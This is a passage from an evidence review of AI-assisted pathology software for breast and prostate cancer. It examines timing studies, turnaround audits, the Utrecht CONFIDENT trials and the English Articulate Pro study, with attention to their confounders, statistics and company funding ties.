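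A hospital that is just introducing a system can't yet have measured its effect on turnaround time. In August 2026, Harrogate and District NHS Foundation Trust in northern England announced a Roche scanner with AI software for breast cancer. Harrogate Informer's *Pioneering AI Technology Introduced at Harrogate NHS Trust* (2026) reports that patients will get "faster diagnoses" and that the system works with "unprecedented speed", but it gives no times for the new system or for earlier practice.

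The software helps pathologists assess HER2, a marker doctors use when deciding whether a patient with breast cancer would benefit from certain drugs. It doesn't look for cancer. A quicker HER2 result could let doctors choose a drug sooner, but the patient would already have been diagnosed with cancer.

When an announcement gives a figure in minutes, it may be computing time, the time the software takes to process a scan. The laboratory must first cut, stain and scan the tissue, and a pathologist must still review the result. The days or weeks before a full report include all of that work, so they can't be fairly compared with computing time alone.

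### Timing four pathologists in Porto

*Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies* (Eloy, Marques and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known timing experiment on prostate biopsies. It took place at Ipatimup, a research institute in Porto with a fully digital pathology laboratory. Four general pathologists with two to nine years of practice each read all 105 slides from 41 men, first without software and then, at least two weeks later, with Paige Prostate. The slides were harder than average, since the original pathologist had used immunohistochemistry (IHC) on all of them. Reading time was measured from when the pathologist opened the image until they had entered the findings in a spreadsheet, so it included some reporting.

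| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per slide | 139 seconds | 108.5 seconds |
| Slides without cancer | 100.5 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Slides with cancer | 253.5 seconds | 206 seconds |
| Requests for IHC, out of 420 readings | 193 (46%) | 153 (36%) |
| Requests for a second opinion | 51 (12%) | 31 (7%) |

Median reading time fell by 22%, or about 30 seconds a slide, which would save six minutes over 12 slides. Accuracy hardly changed (95.0% without the software and 93.8% with it). The time saving is far smaller than the 65.5% in da Silva's simulation or the 55% in Retamero's lymph-node study. That makes sense, because a pathologist who has found prostate cancer still has to grade and measure it.

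The pathologists all read without the software first, so practice could explain some of the gain. The change of viewer may have reduced the gain, because they had used one viewing program every day for two years but had to use Paige's own viewer in the second round. Both rounds took place on a screen, so a switch from microscope to screen can't explain the result.

The fall in IHC requests could affect turnaround more than the seconds saved in reading, but it is less certain. The laboratory had already stained every slide, and the pathologists opened the stained image only if they would have ordered it in practice. Some may have remembered in the second round what the stain had shown in the first. Nobody had to wait for a stain, so the experiment can't show how many days the software would save.

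All eight authors worked at Portuguese institutions, and none at Paige. Paige now lists the paper first among the references on its website.

### Measured turnaround in Porto and Antwerp

*Clinical advantages in providing artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Eloy, Asaturova and colleagues, 2025) is a second study from the Porto group. It compares 25 men whose specimens the laboratory registered between March 2021 and April 2023, before it introduced Paige Prostate, with 30 men from the following year. All 55 had prostate cancer and later had surgery to remove the prostate. The time from registration to signed report fell from 72 to 48 hours, apparently counting only working days (p = 0.002). Browning and colleagues cite this study when they discuss their own 30-hour reduction at one English hospital.

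Reading six minutes faster can't explain a full day's reduction in turnaround time. Avoiding IHC stains might explain part of it. If each avoided request saved three days, about one man in three would have to avoid IHC to bring the average down by one day. In the timing experiment, requests on slides with cancer fell from 57% to 43%, a drop of only about one slide in seven. The 2025 paper doesn't compare IHC use between the two groups, so it's hard to know how much avoiding stains contributed. Other changes in the laboratory over those three years could account for the rest.

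The sample also leaves out men with benign biopsies and men who chose active surveillance. Among the men included, the median time from biopsy to surgery fell from 57 to 44 days, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). The hospital doesn't recommend surgery within four weeks of the biopsy, which limits how much an earlier report can shorten the wait. The researchers had no specific funding for the study, but they thank Paige for support they don't describe.

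*Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* (Deman, Broeckx and colleagues, 2025), a larger audit from Antwerp, compared 528 prostate biopsy cases from 2023 with 526 from 2024, when pathologists used Ibex's prostate software. The laboratory was fully digital in both years. Timing began when the laboratory assigned the scanned case to a pathologist, so the figures exclude processing, staining and scanning.

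| | 2023, without the software | 2024, with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Turnaround, January to March | 1.65 days | 1.94 days |
| Turnaround, April to December | 2.09 days | 1.71 days |
| IHC slides per case, January to March | 2.98 | 2.26 |
| IHC slides per case, April to December | 2.89 | 2.13 |

Reports were about seven hours slower in the first three months and nine hours faster after that. Over the whole year, they were about four hours faster on average. Deman and colleagues treat the first three months as a period of adaptation and emphasize the nine-hour gain.

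The paper suggests that the drop in IHC could be the main reason for the faster reports. But turnaround got worse at first, even though IHC use had already fallen by about a quarter, so fewer stains alone can't have been enough to speed up reporting. The software also filled in part of the report automatically, which may have saved time regardless of how well it detected cancer. The study had no outside funding, and the paper declares no relevant conflicts of interest, although the researchers' laboratory has a unit for partnerships with companies, including Ibex.

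### Other reasons turnaround changes

In Antwerp, turnaround varied more in 2023, without the software, than in 2024, with it. It rose by more than ten hours after the first quarter of 2023, but fell by less than six hours after the first quarter of 2024. Deman and colleagues think it rose in 2023 because more urological pathologists had been on site early in the year. If so, comparing the first quarters of the two years makes the software look worse than it was. The staffing may not have affected the later gain, but a year-to-year audit can't rule out other changes of the same size.

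The cause of a change in turnaround time is easy to misidentify. *Informatics driven quality improvement in the modern histology lab* describes a laboratory where prostate biopsy reports became slow in 2019. Managers first blamed a staff shortage. When they sorted the cases by clinic, they found that all the delayed specimens came from one surgical centre and had been left where staff overlooked them. After they corrected this, every prostate case met the target by the following month. If the laboratory had introduced AI software that month, the improvement would probably have been attributed to the software.

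When a department clears a backlog, the reports it issues that month include the cases that have waited longest, so average turnaround rises before it falls. If the department introduces AI software just afterwards, the software will seem to have caused the fall. Chenery's *Transforming histopathology* describes staff shortages and a national push to reduce backlogs in British laboratories, so turnaround there may be changing for reasons unrelated to AI.

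The mix of cases also affects reading time. In the Porto experiment, slides with cancer took about 2.5 times as long to read as slides without it, so a laboratory that receives a higher share of benign biopsies one year will have a shorter average reading time, even if it changes nothing about how it works.

Meeting schedules can cancel out or enlarge the time saved by faster reporting. British government guidance, *Issuing provisional or verbal pathology reports*, advises teams to postpone discussion of a patient to the next meeting if the pathologist still needs IHC. If a team meets every Thursday, having a report ready on Tuesday instead of Wednesday doesn't bring the treatment decision forward, but having it ready on Wednesday instead of Friday brings the decision forward by a week. The choice of measure can also hide gains. NHS England's *Histopathology Performance Data* (2026) gives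 the share of cases that laboratories report within ten days, which would stay the same if a laboratory cut its turnaround from five days to four.

New scanners are a particular problem because laboratories often need them before they can use AI. Scanning adds a step, but staff no longer have to sort glass slides into cases and send them to pathologists, so digital reading can lengthen or shorten turnaround even without AI. If a hospital installs the scanner and the software together, as Harrogate did, a comparison with the previous year measures their combined effect. To isolate the software's effect, the hospital would need a period of reading on screen without it, as Antwerp had.

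In a stronger design, pathologists use the software on some cases and not on others during the same months, ideally with the cases assigned at random. Staffing, backlogs and meetings then affect both groups of cases about equally. Deman and colleagues note that a recent prospective trial in Utrecht did not confirm the savings in hands-on time seen in earlier experiments.

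## Prospective studies in Dutch hospitals

University Medical Center Utrecht ran two trials on patients' current cases. CONFIDENT-B tested Visiopharm's software on lymph nodes from people with breast cancer, and CONFIDENT-P tested Paige's software on prostate biopsies. In both trials, pathologists alternated between working with and without the software about every two weeks, which avoids many of the problems of comparing one year with the next. Both trials mainly tested whether the software saves money on immunohistochemistry, rather than whether it helps pathologists miss fewer cancers.

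### CONFIDENT-B: lymph nodes in breast cancer

Surgeons remove the sentinel nodes, the first lymph nodes that fluid from a breast tumour reaches, to check whether the cancer has spread. Van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024) report in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* that specialist breast pathologists examined 190 sentinel-node specimens from 182 patients between September 2022 and May 2023. They read 100 with AI software and 90 without it (the control arm).

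The size of a metastasis affects treatment. Patients with macrometastases (2 mm or more) or micrometastases (under 2 mm) usually need further treatment. Isolated tumour cells, in clusters of 0.2 mm or less, usually matter only if the patient had drug treatment before surgery.

Both arms followed the same rule for IHC. The pathologist first read the slides with the standard stain, and if they saw a metastasis, they reported it without IHC. If they saw none, the laboratory stained a matching set of slides, about nine per specimen. Specimens without metastases therefore always had IHC, and the software could save stains only when it helped the pathologist see a metastasis that they would otherwise have overlooked. The main comparison covers the 59 specimens with metastases:

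| Metastases that pathologists found only with IHC | With the software | Without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells | 8 of 11 | 7 of 7 |
| Micrometastases | 2 of 10 | 7 of 14 |
| Macrometastases | 0 of 4 | 1 of 13 |
| All | 10 of 25 (40%) | 15 of 34 (44%) |

The relative risk of needing IHC was 0.907 (95% CI 0.467 to 1.654), which is compatible with anything from a halving of the risk to a large increase. After adjustment for metastasis size, the relative risk was 0.680 (95% CI 0.347 to 0.878), which is the result given in the abstract.

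The adjustment is reasonable because the software arm happened to have more specimens with isolated tumour cells, which pathologists rarely see with the standard stain. If its 25 specimens had needed IHC at the control arm's rates for each size, about 16 would have needed it instead of 10. But the headline result therefore depends on about six specimens, and the difference was not statistically significant for any one size.

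Across all specimens, the software arm used more IHC. Under the trial's rule, 85 of its 100 specimens needed the stain, against 71 of 90 (79%) in the control arm. This was because the software arm contained more specimens without metastases, not because of the software. Still, the researchers had based the trial's size on a fall in IHC use from 82% to 65% of all specimens, and had chosen a one-sided test because they thought IHC use could not be higher with the software.

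The choice of main measure also calls for some caution. In *CONFIDENT-trial protocol*, Flach, Stathonikos and colleagues defined it as the number of IHC stains in each arm. The number of stains per detected metastasis appears in the ISRCTN registry entry, *Using artificial intelligence to help doctors and scientists in the lab* (2023), which dates from eight months after the first patient enrolled. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues explain that the trial did not require registration and that they registered it late because their industrial partners wanted it registered. They also say that, before the analysis, they had identified metastasis size as a factor to consider.

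### Sensitivity, time and cost in CONFIDENT-B

The abstract's "up to 30% improved sensitivity" refers to micrometastases. Pathologists found 8 of 10 on the standard slides with the software and 7 of 14 without it, a difference of 30 percentage points. With so few specimens, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 97% with the software and from 23% to 77% without it. For metastases of all sizes, sensitivity was 60% with the software and 56% without it.

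These figures describe what pathologists saw before IHC. In both arms, the laboratory then stained every specimen that looked negative, so the trial can't show that the software prevented a missed metastasis in a final report. It can't measure false-positive diagnoses either, because nobody checked the metastases that pathologists reported from the standard slides.

On its own, the software marked all 17 macrometastases, 23 of the 24 micrometastases and 8 of the 18 specimens with isolated tumour cells. It outlines suspicious areas in red, orange or yellow, and the researchers counted an outline of any colour as a detection. Pathologists had to review about ten outlines per slide on average, seven of them yellow, the lowest level of suspicion. Most false alarms, such as blood vessels and nerves, were easy to recognise. *Weakly supervised artificial intelligence for multi-cancer detection of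 lymph node metastasis* cites an earlier study by Challa and colleagues in which Visiopharm's tool found all 46 metastases but had a specificity of only 41.5%.

A researcher sat next to the pathologist and timed the readings with a stopwatch. Reading a specimen took an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds with the software and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it (p = 0.028), even though the timed specimens in the software arm had more slides. However, there were only 27 measurements, 23 of them on the same pathologist. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues also warn that pathologists might read the standard slides more carefully if they knew that IHC would not follow. Turnaround time was not one of the trial's outcomes.

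The saving of about €3,000 is an estimate for the whole trial. The researchers applied the control arm's rates of IHC use to all the specimens and assumed nine stains per specimen at €25 each. This gave a cost of €36,450 without the software, equivalent to 162 stained specimens, from which they subtracted the actual cost of €33,275. According to the paper, the laboratory stained 154 specimens (two fewer than the rule implies). Avoiding IHC on eight specimens accounts for €1,800 of the saving, at nine stains each. The other €1,375 appears only because the laboratory used slightly fewer than nine stains per specimen on average.

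Neither figure includes the price of the software. Based on informal talks with companies, the researchers suggest that €1 to €3 per image would be reasonable, and argue that saving €25 per avoided stain easily outweighs this. But a laboratory would pay for every image and avoid stains on only a few specimens. At that price, the software would have cost between €945 and €2,835 for the roughly 945 slides in the software arm, which could use up most or all of the saving.

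In its announcement of the results, UMC Utrecht said the savings could reach tens of thousands of euros a year. The paper estimates savings of €1,500 to €3,500 per 100 specimens under the current IHC rules, which comes to roughly €4,000 to €10,000 a year at the trial's rate of about 285 specimens a year.

Saving tens of thousands of euros would require a different rule. The researchers propose that when a pathologist using the software sees no metastasis, the laboratory should do IHC only if the patient had drug treatment before surgery. This would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, but it would remove a safeguard that the trial needed, since pathologists using the software overlooked two of the ten micrometastases and IHC revealed both. Heat damage had hidden one on the standard slide. The software had outlined the other in yellow and orange, but the pathologist missed it. The researchers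 accept some risk because IHC is also expensive and imperfect. Even with both stains, pathologists examine only about 10% of the tissue block.

### CONFIDENT-P: prostate biopsies

In *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025) report results from CONFIDENT-P, a smaller study of 82 patients and 237 slides. Cancer was present in 64 patients and on 143 slides.

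With the software, the relative risk of IHC use per detected cancer was 0.55 counted by patient (95% CI 0.39 to 0.72) and 0.41 by slide (95% CI 0.29 to 0.52). The researchers estimated the saving at €1,700, or 34 stains at €50 each. These reductions are larger than the one in CONFIDENT-B, and here the confidence intervals are well below 1, so the reductions are unlikely to be due to chance.

But the two arms followed different rules for ordering IHC. UMC Utrecht routinely stained every prostate biopsy with IHC in advance, and pathologists in the control arm used the standard stain and IHC. In the software arm, pathologists started with the standard stain and the software's output, and requested IHC if they saw no cancer or were unsure. The trial therefore tested the software and a new ordering rule together.

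If every cancer in the control arm counted as using IHC, as the hospital's routine implies, the relative risks equal the share of cancers in the software arm that needed IHC, 55% counted by patient and 41% counted by slide. Isolating the software's effect would require knowing how often pathologists without the software would have requested IHC under the new rule.

In the protocol, Flach and colleagues assumed that, without IHC, pathologists could detect 50% of tumours when working alone and 80% with the software. If the 50% figure is right, the new rule alone would have produced a relative risk of 0.50, about the same as the trial's result.

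The Porto timing experiment described earlier gives another estimate, because its pathologists followed the same rule with and without Paige Prostate. They requested IHC on 57% of slides with cancer without the software and 43% with it, a ratio of about 0.75. If the software had the same effect in Utrecht, pathologists working without it would have requested IHC on about 55% of slides with cancer (0.41 ÷ 0.75). The new rule would then explain 45 of the 59 percentage points by which IHC use fell, and the software the other 14. This estimate is rough because the Porto pathologists were generalists reading difficult slides.

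Both estimates suggest that most of the saving came from the ordering rule, which a hospital could change without buying software. Blilie and colleagues note that the International Society of Urological Pathology recommends IHC for small areas that remain doubtful with the standard stain. A laboratory that already orders it this way would probably save less than Utrecht did. The software may still have some effect of its own, and Browning and colleagues also report less IHC use in England.

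The plan described in Paige's *Examining the Impact of AI on Pathology* (2023) allowed a fairer comparison. Pathologists in both arms would mark each case as malignant, doubtful or benign before consulting IHC. Comparing the share of cancers marked as doubtful or benign in each arm would show the software's effect even if the laboratory had stained everything in advance.

The software did not save reading time on standard slides. The median time per slide was 139 seconds with it and 112 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). These medians exclude the time pathologists spent on IHC slides, of which the software arm had fewer. The result contrasts with the 22% saving in Porto, possibly because two specialists in urological pathology read the Utrecht biopsies and had less to gain than Porto's generalists. In *Improving prostate cancer detection and grading using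 novel digital technologies*, Flach (2024) concludes that hospitals need to integrate such software better with their existing systems.

Pathologists were confident or highly confident in 80% of their diagnoses with the software and 56% without it. Greater confidence could make them more willing to report a cancer without IHC, but the trial does not show that they made fewer errors. As in CONFIDENT-B, the laboratory used IHC on every slide where the pathologist saw no cancer. This protected patients in both arms, but it also meant the software probably had few missed cancers to prevent.

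### Grade changes at two hospitals

The third study looked at whether pathologists change their diagnosis after seeing the software's output. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026) covers 130 consecutive cases of suspected prostate cancer at two Dutch hospitals between January and June 2025. One of three urological pathologists read each biopsy without the software. The Paige Prostate Suite then analysed it, and the pathologist read it again with the software's output.

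The researchers separately assessed each of the 283 biopsy entries from the 130 cases. The two readings agreed on whether cancer was present in 279 of them (98.6%). All four disagreements involved Grade Group 1 cancer, which typically needs no active treatment. Even if the pathologist had first missed the cancer in all four, the software would not have detected any additional higher-grade cancer.

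It had more influence on grading. The Grade Group changed in 30 of the 182 entries with cancer (16.5%), by one grade in 24 and by two in six. Eleven of the changes were between Grade Groups 1 and 2, which could affect whether a man is offered active surveillance. But doctors plan treatment for the patient as a whole, so a change in one entry might make no difference if another had a higher grade.

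The study does not establish whether the new grades were better. The researchers used the pathologist's first reading as the reference standard, so they could not distinguish a change that improved a grade from one that introduced a mistake. The paper's suggestion that the software may ensure "more accurate patient management" therefore needs other evidence.

In Bulten and colleagues' reader study, software moved pathologists' grades closer to those of an expert panel, so some of the Dutch changes were probably corrections too. Researchers could find out how many by having an expert panel grade the 30 entries without knowing which grade came first. For men who later had surgery, they could also compare both biopsy grades with the grade of the whole prostate. Some changes might have happened without the software, because the pathologist looked twice.

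### Funding and company ties

The Hanarth Foundation in the Netherlands funded the CONFIDENT trials. Their shared ISRCTN entry lists Paige as a second funder, although only CONFIDENT-P used Paige's software. Paul van Diest, who conceived the trials and heads the pathology department, is on the scientific advisory boards of Paige and of Sectra, whose image viewer the hospital uses. In the disclosures for a conference abstract about CONFIDENT-P, Flach and colleagues report that Flach's institution received research funding from Paige.

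According to the protocol, neither Paige nor Visiopharm would have access to the data. For CONFIDENT-B, the hospital bought Visiopharm's software, and all the authors worked at UMC Utrecht. CONFIDENT-P has closer company ties; Paige described it in 2023 as a joint project with the hospital. The abstract of the two-hospital study does not list a funder.

### Alternating periods and randomisation

CONFIDENT used the calendar date to determine whether each patient's biopsy was read with the software. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned at random and nobody can predict the next assignment. Assigning by date was easier to organise, and the pathologists had said that switching between reading with and without the software from case to case would be impractical in a busy laboratory.

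The researchers thought the mix of cases was very unlikely to change during the trials. In CONFIDENT-B, however, 25% of specimens in the software arm contained metastases, compared with 38% in the control arm, and there were 4 macrometastases in the software arm and 13 in the control arm. Randomisation can also produce uneven groups, especially in a small trial, but the usual statistical tests allow for differences that arise by chance.

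Those tests work less well when patients enter a trial in blocks. Patients whose specimens arrive in the same two weeks may share a pathologist or a batch of stain, so their results are not fully independent. CONFIDENT-B ran for about 32 weeks, so each arm had only eight two-week blocks. Its main analysis adjusts for metastasis size but not for block.

A known schedule also lets people influence which arm a case joins, for instance by holding a difficult specimen until the software is available. There is no sign that this happened in Utrecht, where the staff who prepared the lymph nodes did not know which arm each specimen would join.

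Software can itself switch between showing and hiding its results. *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT* describes a three-week hospital trial in 2022 in which the system analysed every scan but randomly hid the result from the radiologist half the time, displaying a notice instead. Pathology software that runs automatically after scanning could do the same.

Sources differ on whether CONFIDENT-P was randomised. ISRCTN lists it as non-randomised, while Flach, Stathonikos and colleagues, in *The CONFIDENT-P trial*, call the allocation "pseudo-randomized". UroToday's report on the same conference presentation, *ASCO GU 2023* (2023), states that specimens "will be randomized". A reader who relied on that report would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

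A randomised trial can also randomise something other than patients. The French larynx study by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues was a randomised crossover trial, but it randomised only whether each pathologist began with or without the software. Articulate Pro did not randomise patients either. ISRCTN lists it as observational, and its sponsor classed it as a service evaluation rather than a clinical trial.

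### How many patients a trial of missed cancers would need

A trial that aimed to show fewer missed cancers would have to be far larger than CONFIDENT. Suppose pathologists miss cancer in 1% of patients and the software halves this to 0.5%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of patients needed in each arm is then approximately:

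n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference the trial is designed to detect. With 4,700 patients per arm, one would expect about 47 missed cancers without the software and 23 or 24 with it.

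The answer depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Missed without the software | Missed with the software | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 2,100 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |

The second row is based on the 70% reduction that Paige advertises. If the true reduction in routine practice were only 20%, as in the last row, the trial would need 70,000 patients in total.

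Paige expected CONFIDENT-P to enrol 90 patients in nine months. At that rate, Utrecht would need almost 80 years to enrol the 9,400 patients required for a trial comparing rates of 1% and 0.5%. A large laboratory could enrol them much faster. CorePlus in Puerto Rico, for example, processed 9,267 prostate cases in three years. Several hospitals could also share the work.

If the trial alternated two-week periods instead of randomising each patient, it would probably need to be even larger. With 50 patients per period and a correlation of 0.01 between their results, the required number would rise by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.01, or about 1.5, to roughly 7,000 per arm.

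Finding the missed cancers could be harder than enrolling the patients. Experts would have to re-read all the biopsies reported as benign in both arms, not just those the software flagged. They would have to do this without knowing which pathologists had used the software, and use immunohistochemistry where needed.

A sequential design, like that of the two-hospital study, would need fewer patients because each case serves as its own control. However, it would need an independent reference standard to measure any reduction in errors.

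## The Articulate Pro study in three English hospitals

Articulate Pro was much larger than either Dutch study of Paige Prostate. Browning and colleagues studied 1,613 prostate biopsy cases at hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol over about two years from June 2022, and pathologists used the software on 1,049 of them. In one part of the study, pathologists diagnosed each case before and after seeing the software's output. In another, the researchers compared cases read with the software to earlier cases read without it. The changed diagnoses come from the first part and the faster reports from the second, so the two results involve different patients and different ways of using the software.

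### The four phases

In phase 1, the baseline, pathologists worked as usual without the software. Phase 2 was a small pilot in which they got used to the software and the study's data-entry system.

Phase 3 was a second read. The pathologist finished the case, including any extra stains or opinions, and locked the report in the study's system before opening the software's output. Certain disagreements between the report and the output required adjudication, meaning the pathologist had to resolve them with immunohistochemistry (IHC) or by asking a colleague before signing the report. In phase 4, a concurrent read, pathologists could look at the output at any time.

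| Cases | Site A | Site B | Site C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, baseline | 303 | 136 | 125 | 564 |
| Phase 2, pilot | 25 | 13 | 10 | 48 |
| Phase 3, second read | 250 | 136 | 11 | 397 |
| Phase 4, concurrent read | 336 | 157 | 111 | 604 |
| All phases | 914 | 442 | 257 | 1,613 |

The researchers assigned the letters A, B and C at random to keep the hospitals anonymous. Site C stopped phase 3 after 11 cases because data entry and compulsory adjudication took too long. The phase 3 results therefore cover the 386 cases from sites A and B.

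Not every disagreement required adjudication. A flag on a benign-looking core needed it if the flag was the only sign of cancer in the case, but not if another core clearly contained cancer. For grade, the pathologist compared the highest Grade Group in the case with the software's highest. The researchers ignored differences between Grade Groups 4 and 5, which seldom affect the immediate choice of treatment.

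Browning and colleagues aimed to include consecutive cases and recorded only 47 exclusions, 14 of them because of problems with the AI platform. But the three hospitals together report about 2,600 prostate biopsies a year, so the study probably includes fewer than half of those received while it ran. Much of the shortfall may be because only 11 pathologists took part and two of the sites started late, but the cases in one phase could still differ from those in another as a result.

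### What changed after the second read

After seeing the software's output and adjudicating, pathologists changed 21 of the 386 reports (5.4%). Nineteen of the changes were to the Grade Group. One case went from benign to cancer and one from benign to atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP). At each site, a board of pathologists and urologists or oncologists then considered whether the first report would have led to different care. They thought it might have in five cases (1.3%):

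| Change to the report | Possible effect | Care the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| Grade Group 3 to 2 | Active surveillance became an option | Hormones and radiotherapy |
| Grade Group 3 to 4 | Treatment became more likely than watchful waiting | Hormones and radiotherapy |
| Grade Group 2 to 3 | Active surveillance was no longer on offer | Surgery |
| Benign to Grade Group 1 | Active surveillance became an option | Active surveillance |
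| Benign to ASAP | Doctors would repeat the biopsy more readily | PSA monitoring |

The first of these men chose radical treatment anyway, so the changes affected the care of four men at most. The abstract describes the five changes as "potentially affecting clinical management", which fits the boards' findings, but the discussion states more strongly that all five patients "would have received different treatment options".

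Five cases are too few for a precise rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for 5 in 386 is 0.4% to 3.0%. For the single change to cancer (0.3%), it is 0.01% to 1.4%. A better denominator for missed cancers is the 67 cases that pathologists first called benign. They revised two of these to cancer or ASAP. That is 3.0%, almost the same as the 3.1% at CorePlus in Puerto Rico, but with only two cases the interval is 0.4% to 10%.

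Twelve of the 19 grade changes were upward and seven were downward. The final grade matched the second pathologist's opinion in 18 cases but the software's grade in only nine, so the software's judgement accounts for fewer of the changes than one might expect. In two cases, the first pathologist had chosen Grade Group 3, the software's grade was 4, and the final report gave 2. In another, the software's grade matched the first pathologist's, but the final grade was lower.

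So the software mostly led pathologists to consult a colleague, whose view usually prevailed. That can be useful, but pathologists disagree about grade so often that a second opinion would probably have changed some grades even in randomly chosen cases. The researchers could have tested how much the software's selection of cases added by also getting second opinions on a random sample of cases where its result matched the first pathologist's.

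The prompting also added work. The rules required adjudication in 142 of the 386 cases (37%), and pathologists chose it in up to 16 more. There were about seven adjudications for each changed report, and about 30 for each change that might have affected the patient's care.

### A cancer the pathologist had already seen

In the one case that changed from benign to cancer, the pathologist had already seen the tiny spot that the software flagged. The pathologist thought it was probably benign but was considering IHC to make sure. Knowing that the software would check the case next, the pathologist locked the report as benign and expected the software to flag the spot. IHC then showed Grade Group 1 cancer, and the patient went on to active surveillance.

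Browning and colleagues write that the pathologist would have requested IHC even if the software had not been available. If that is right, phase 3 contains no clear example of the software finding a cancer that a pathologist had overlooked. They conclude that describing the software as picking up cancers that people "missed" is too simple, because pathologists work differently when they know it will check the case.

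This is also a problem for the second-read design. The locked report is supposed to be what the pathologist would have written without the software, but in this case it wasn't. The researchers learned of it only because the pathologist told them, and similar shortcuts could explain some of the other 20 changes. On the other hand, ASAP rose from 5.9% of site A's cases at baseline to 9.2% in phase 3, and the researchers suggest that pathologists may have looked harder, or overthought cases, to avoid being caught out.

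### The software's own errors

Browning and colleagues also compared the software's output with the final report, treating both cancer and ASAP as positive. A case counted as flagged if the software marked any of its slides.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, second read | 204 of 211 (96.7%) | 23 of 39 (59.0%) |
| Site B, second read | 106 of 110 (96.4%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) |
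| Site A, concurrent read | 267 of 269 (99.3%) | 60 of 67 (89.6%) |
| Site B, concurrent read | 123 of 123 (100%) | 28 of 34 (82.4%) |
| Site C, concurrent read | 81 of 85 (95.3%) | 26 of 26 (100%) |

The software flagged nothing in 17 cases where the final report was positive. These were two of about 744 cases with cancer and 15 of about 55 with ASAP (27%). The cancer result is impressive, even though counting by case raises sensitivity. As at Yale, however, a cancer that both the pathologist and the software missed would count as a correct negative.

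The pathologists said that the software was most useful when it flagged nothing, because that supported a benign diagnosis. But 11 of the 54 unflagged cases in phase 3 (20%) had ASAP or cancer in the final report, nine of them ASAP and two cancer. The absence of a flag was therefore less reassuring than the pathologists seem to have felt.

Specificity is less certain, and ranged from 59% to 100%. Browning and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to the small number of benign cases, and describe the confidence intervals for the two phases as "not so dissimilar". At site A, however, the interval is 42.1% to 74.4% for the second read and 79.7% to 95.7% for the concurrent read, so the two don't overlap.

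Another explanation is that pathologists who could see the output sometimes went along with it. At site A, the final report differed from the software's result in 9.2% of cases in the second read and 2.7% in the concurrent read. At site B, the share fell from 7.4% to 3.8%. Unflagged cases with a positive report became rarer at both sites. Flagged cases with a benign report fell from 16 to seven at site A but stayed at six at site B. The software was the same throughout. If pathologists were adopting its answers, the phase 4 figures would overstate its accuracy, because they partly measure pathologists' agreement with it. A different mix of cases could also have produced the pattern.

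The software's grades matched the pathologist's first grade in 117 of 183 cancers at site A and 50 of 98 at site B. Kappa was 0.51 at site A and 0.38 at site B, which Browning and colleagues consider not very different from the agreement between two pathologists. In 26 of the 281 cancers, the software and the pathologist were more than one Grade Group apart.

### Turnaround in phase 4

To measure speed, the researchers compared turnaround time in phase 4 with the baseline at each site, adjusting for whether the diagnosis was benign, ASAP or cancer.

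| Average turnaround | Baseline | Concurrent read | Adjusted change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 163.4 hours | 130.6 hours | −30.1 hours (−40.7 to −19.5) |
| Site B | 134.4 hours | 140.1 hours | +6.4 hours (−7.8 to +20.6) |
| Site C | 302.7 hours | 274.3 hours | −28.9 hours (−61.1 to +3.4) |

Only the change at site A was statistically significant. All four pathologists there became faster, and timers in the data-entry system also recorded less activity per case, especially for ASAP and complex cases. Site A had the most cases and the most experience with the software, and its pathologists could open the output directly from the laboratory's computer system. Browning and colleagues think these advantages explain its result.

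The Articulate Pro study attributes the lack of improvement at site B to its routine of having a second pathologist report every case. Reports there are ready in time for the treatment meeting, so the pace depends on the meeting date. This is plausible, but it means that patients at a hospital organised like site B may not get their results any sooner.

For site C, the researchers suggest that the study had too few cases to confirm a real improvement of about 29 hours. That may be true, but the staff also changed. Only two of the four pathologists in phase 4 had taken part in the baseline, and only one of those two became faster.

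There are also signs that the software does not account for all of site A's 30-hour reduction. After adjustment, the time a case spent with the pathologist fell by 24.7 hours. The other five hours or so came from the laboratory stage, before the pathologist received the case, and the software can't speed up cutting or staining. Either something else at site A improved between the two phases, or the cases became easier to process.

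Avoided stains don't fully explain the time saved either. The share of cases with IHC at site A fell by 14.8 percentage points. In the Oxford audit by Chatrian and colleagues, cases with IHC took 77 hours longer than those without. If every avoided request saved that long, the average would fall by about 11 hours, and quicker reading saves only minutes. The remaining hours could reflect shorter queues, perhaps because pathologists had more time, or changes in staffing and workload, which can affect any before-and-after comparison.

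The type of biopsy also changed. At site A, the share of biopsies taken through the skin under local anaesthetic fell from 51% to 33%, and at site C it rose from 52% to 86%. Browning and colleagues report no significant change in the number of cores per case, but they adjusted their turnaround analysis only for diagnosis.

The Royal College of Pathologists expects laboratories to report 80% of cases within seven days of the biopsy and 90% within ten, according to NICE's *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026). (NICE advises the NHS, Britain's public health service, on which treatments and tests to use.) Site A's average fell from 6.8 days to 5.4, so more reports could well have been on time, as Browning and colleagues suggest, but they don't give the share that were. Site C's average was still 11.4 days with the software.

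### Fewer stains, and how to read an odds ratio

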